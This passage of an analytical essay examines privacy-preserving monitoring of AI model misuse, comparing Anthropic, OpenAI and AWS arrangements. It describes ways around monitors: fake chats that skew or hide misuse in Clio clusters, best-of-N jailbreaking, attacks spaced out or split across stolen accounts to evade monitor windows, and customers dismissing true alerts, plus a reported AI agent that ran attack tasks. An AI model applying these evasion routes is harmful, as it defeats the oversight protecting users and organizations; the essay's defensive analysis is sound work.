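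These figures cover only the noise. The model can also give a transcript the wrong label, and analysts can't read the transcripts to check. Anthropic had this problem in its pilot, where some questions worked well on public chats but gave misleading categories on real ones.

### Fake chats that expose nobody

Differential privacy offers little protection against an attacker who only wants to change what the developer believes, not learn anyone's secrets. It limits the influence of one conversation, and for 50 fake conversations ε can be up to 50 times as large. Urania's noise would hide a keyword that appears once, but not one that 50 fake chats repeat.

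If each upload in Google's system receives one label, a fake upload can add at most one to a label's count, so inflating a common label takes about as many fakes as raising the rate of a range-checked flag. Making a new problem appear takes far fewer. With the threshold at about 14, 15 fake uploads have about an 80% chance of getting an invented label published.

Fake uploads don't reduce the privacy of real ones here, because the amount of noise doesn't depend on how many users are real. This is an advantage over a minimum cluster size, which protects people only if the other members of the cluster are real. But neither the privacy guarantee nor attestation ensures that the published numbers are accurate.

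In Clio, fake chats can affect a summary's wording as well as a cluster's size. Each chat counts equally toward the size, but a language model's summary may reflect the text of only a few. The attack on Clio doesn't show how few fake chats are enough to change a summary, because almost every chat in the affected clusters was fake.

Fake chats could also hide misuse. Suppose 100 abusive conversations have the highest concern rating, 5, and the users responsible add 400 harmless ones on the same subject, each rated 1. If all 500 are grouped into one cluster, its average rating is only 1.8, and staff who look for high averages may overlook it. Clio's developers acknowledge that adversaries might evade it.

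In its threat model for the pilot, Anthropic excludes planted chats that only distort a study, because it considers them a problem of research integrity rather than privacy. That is reasonable for a privacy audit, but a developer that uses the same clusters to decide which classifier to fix still needs some defence against planted chats.

Account checks and a limit on chats per user would make both kinds of attack harder. Clio's safety runs may be a better defence, because many similar chats from coordinated accounts exposed the spam operation. Anthropic could do a safety run first, remove the accounts it finds, and then sample conversations for research. The researchers would still see only large clusters, but to protect the results from fake chats, Anthropic would have to examine small clusters and trace them to accounts.

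## Alerts that must point to one account

Anthropic's staff had to trace a cluster of conversations back to the accounts behind it before they could remove the spam operation that Clio exposed. Enforcement always requires identifying accounts, and an alert that identifies one account has a group size of one. A developer can learn from a total of 200 firings among 10,000 assistants that misuse is common, but not which account to suspend.

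Adding noise to an alert that must point to one account makes it useless. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the accounts that misuse a model, and differential privacy at ε = 1 covers everything an account does. The other 10% of offenders go unflagged, and innocent accounts can go unflagged at most 2.72 times as often, or 27% of the time, so the monitor must flag at least 73% of them. To flag only 0.1% of innocent accounts, it would need an ε of at least 6.8, which lets one account change the probability of a result by a factor of about 900. Privacy has to come from limiting what the alert contains and who can read the conversations behind it.

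### Misuse that no single request reveals

Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as not storing prompts or responses after the system has answered. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but they can't compare it with requests from last week.

In a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described what such checks miss. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from someone defending the software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes a larger case, an operation against roughly 50 organizations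 in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would get through about 95% of the time.

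Detecting these attacks requires different kinds of stored data. A list of past classifier results, without any text, could reveal 300 blocked attempts from one account, and Anthropic keeps such results even for ZDR customers. The list wouldn't help with Houze's example if neither conversation triggered a classifier. In that case, the monitor would need the conversations themselves, or at least a description of them.

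### Who keeps the conversations

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5. The change affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored consumer conversations. According to an August risk report that Axios quotes, the company expected the rule to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

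Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs other companies' models, changed its version of the rule within months. In June, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told customers that using Fable 5 required them to let Bedrock share their data with the model's provider. By October, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* specified that AWS would keep the data and do any human review itself. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic a classifier flags. This exposes less data, but it can discard both halves of Houze's example.

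OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19. Anthropic published *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23. The table compares the three arrangements, using the companies' own pages and, for the beta, Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* and Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

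| | 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | On the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's (in development) | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the monitor reads | Up to 30 days of prompts and outputs | Related interactions, over an unstated period | A rolling window of stored traffic |
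| What the customer receives | No alert described | The full alert | Harm category, case status and IDs of flagged transcripts |
| What the developer receives | Flagged conversations, except on Bedrock | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring data, without prompts or responses |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic staff, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer, who reports back to Anthropic |

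Metz reports that under Anthropic's new system, customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but can now store them in their own cloud accounts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the stored records may include the model's reasoning.

Anthropic also gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, and AWS set December 31 as the end of that period. For those customers, Anthropic went without the stored conversations it had called essential weeks earlier. This may have been a reasonable concession to banks and hospitals, but it left a gap in the monitoring.

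### Gaps between the records

The monitor in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards checks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. A stolen key is hard to detect from single requests because each may look like ordinary work. According to Metz, Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. She doesn't report how often the scans run or how many days of traffic each one covers.

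The length of the window matters because an attacker can space out the steps, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out in September. If an attack takes 12 requests sent three days apart, a monitor that compares 30 days of traffic can examine about ten of them together, while one that compares a single day of traffic can never examine more than one.

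Storing each customer's data separately could create another gap. An attacker with stolen keys from ten companies could split the work evenly among their accounts, leaving a tenth of the evidence in each. Neither developer explains in its announcement whether its monitor can compare conversations across customers. Anthropic could still compare the alerts it receives, but only if the parts look suspicious enough to trigger alerts.

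According to Abdullahi, the beta also excludes code-execution containers, uploaded files, batch results and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. The last exclusion is awkward because the system is partly meant to catch agents that exceed their users' intentions. Real-time classifiers still apply to Claude, so the exclusions don't necessarily leave these uses without safeguards.

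### What customers have to take on trust

A customer that stores conversations in its own cloud account can check some of the privacy claims. It can see where the files are, set the access rules, and read a log of when someone used its encryption keys. The log doesn't show what happened to the text after decryption.

The model has to process a prompt before anyone can store the conversation, and the monitor has to process it again later. A customer who holds the keys to the stored copy can't use them to prevent a provider from making another copy at either point. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's commitment that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer, but a customer can't confirm this by inspecting its own storage.

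OpenAI promises that its staff can't see the underlying content, even after a flag. Its August preview doesn't explain where the monitor decrypts the data, how it accesses the customer's key, or what stops an employee from changing the monitor to copy the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted at the time that outsiders couldn't check the central claim without more technical detail.

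OpenAI planned to publish a white paper with that detail in September. A news search for the paper by name did not find it, although OpenAI may have released it without press coverage. The published case for Private Safety Processing therefore rests on the company's description of its design.

Neither announcement mentions a TEE or attestation, which could show customers what monitoring program had access to their data. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs Anthropic's safeguards and the data stay in that provider's environment, so the company that wants the alerts is separate from the company that handles the text. Customers still have to trust Amazon or Google, but many already store sensitive data with them.

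OpenAI is also testing private inference with a few customers, according to Metz. Private inference would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model processes them, which would address the first opportunity to copy them.

Narrow alerts can also reveal more than their size suggests. An alert with eight categories and four severity levels has only 32 possible values, or five bits of information. But if the developer can change what the monitor looks for, each alert can answer a new question. Twenty yes/no answers about one company's conversations could distinguish a million possibilities. To limit this, the developer could publish the monitor's rules and let customers approve changes, much as phones in Google's Recorder system approve the programs that may process a transcript.

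### What a false flag costs

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false flags. Suppose a bank has 10,000 accounts, one of which misuses the model in a given month. A monitor that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts produces about ten false flags and 0.9 true ones on average, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

Under the 30-day policy, a false flag can lead an approved Anthropic reviewer to read a harmless conversation. Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter, which protects customers against secret reading. But Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years instead of 30 days.

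Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps that conversation away from Anthropic's staff and has the customer review it. According to Abdullahi, the customer's team has seven calendar days to review the transcripts and respond. A large bank has people to do this, but a small firm may have to take someone off other work, and it also pays for the storage.

OpenAI's design can create a different problem. OpenAI may restrict a customer based on an alert's category and severity, and the customer can then appeal by sharing relevant information. For a law firm, that information may be privileged, so the firm could be barred from sharing the evidence that would clear it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* observed that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

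Attackers could also cause flags on purpose. Many companies build public chatbots on these models, and anyone can type suspicious requests into one. The alert might identify the company's account even though a stranger sent the requests. A developer that sees only "cyber, high severity" can't tell who sent them, so an automatic suspension would let the stranger shut down the company's chatbot.

### When a customer clears a true flag

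In earlier examples, users could send false reports because they controlled the reporting software. Here the model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider can record each conversation before passing it to the customer. A customer can't invent the original record but might alter or delete the stored copy.

Exame reports that Anthropic stores the safety records in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. This would make it hard to find and rewrite an incriminating sentence. The format alone wouldn't stop someone who controls the storage account from deleting a whole day's files or withdrawing the monitor's access.

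A chain of fingerprints could expose such changes. In a toy version, the provider multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the next record and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the records 12, 45 and 30 produce fingerprints of 12, 68 and 31. If the customer deletes the 45, the last fingerprint becomes 53. The provider only needs to remember the 31 to notice that something is missing. Real fingerprint functions make it impractical to find substitute records that give the same result.

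Keeping a fingerprint need not conflict with ZDR. Anthropic already lets one ZDR-eligible feature, which diagnoses problems with cached prompts, keep cryptographic hashes briefly. Anthropic's September announcement and the press accounts of the beta don't describe a check for deleted or altered safety records, though the technical documentation may.

Intact records don't help if the customer reviews them badly. In the bank example, a reviewer who clears every flag unread is right 92% of the time. The developer could test reviewers with invented transcripts that clearly show misuse, which would expose no real conversation. If a reviewer clears half of all true cases, five tests would catch at least one mistake 97% of the time.

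A compromised customer is harder to help. If an intruder has stolen only a key for using the model, the customer is a victim and its security team has a strong reason to investigate an alert. But an intruder who also controls the cloud account or the alert queue can misuse the model and dismiss the resulting alert.

A malicious customer doesn't need to break in. Anthropic limits the program to eligible organizations, which makes it harder for a criminal group to join through a fake company. Anthropic also receives its own alert, so the customer can't hide that a flag occurred. But Anthropic can't read the transcripts to check the customer's explanation.

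Anthropic could look for customers that clear suspiciously many flags. If customers confirm 8% of their flags on average, an honest customer with 60 flags has about a 0.7% chance of clearing them all. But among 500 honest customers with 60 flags each, three or four would do so on average. A security company may also trigger more false flags than a retailer, so this pattern is reason to question a customer but not to ban it.

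OpenAI decides on enforcement itself, so customers don't have the final say and a false denial is less effective. But OpenAI has no more evidence than Anthropic unless the customer shares it. Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that this kind of system is feasible and that verification is the difficult part. The same applies to Anthropic's design.

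AWS may ask a customer about suspected violations and suspend access if the customer doesn't reply. This works against customers who ignore the question, but not against those who promptly send a plausible lie.

### Totals for rates, alerts for accounts

A developer that separates measurement from enforcement does not have to read conversations for every purpose. It can use range-checked totals for measurement, including comparisons between large groups of users. It then needs alerts only when someone may have to investigate or restrict a particular account.

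Customers can also report how often alerts are wrong through totals. OpenAI's preview doesn't require them to report the outcome of each review, and appeals are a biased sample because many customers won't file them. Suppose 500 customers receive 5,000 alerts in a month and confirm 400. Each sends its number of confirmed alerts, capped at 20, through secure aggregation. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the total has an error of about 28, so OpenAI would measure the 8% confirmation rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. One dishonest customer could shift the rate by at most 0.4 points.

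OpenAI could use that figure to help raise the threshold for a category that produces too many false alerts. But the figure alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether a particular customer had dismissed a true alert. OpenAI would also need the customer's evidence, or an independent reviewer whom both sides trusted to read it.

The totals and the alerts can still reveal more together than separately. If an exact total shows one firing in a group of 20 accounts, and an alert identifies the account where it happened, the developer knows that the other 19 reported none. The totals therefore need noise, even though it can't be added to the alerts.
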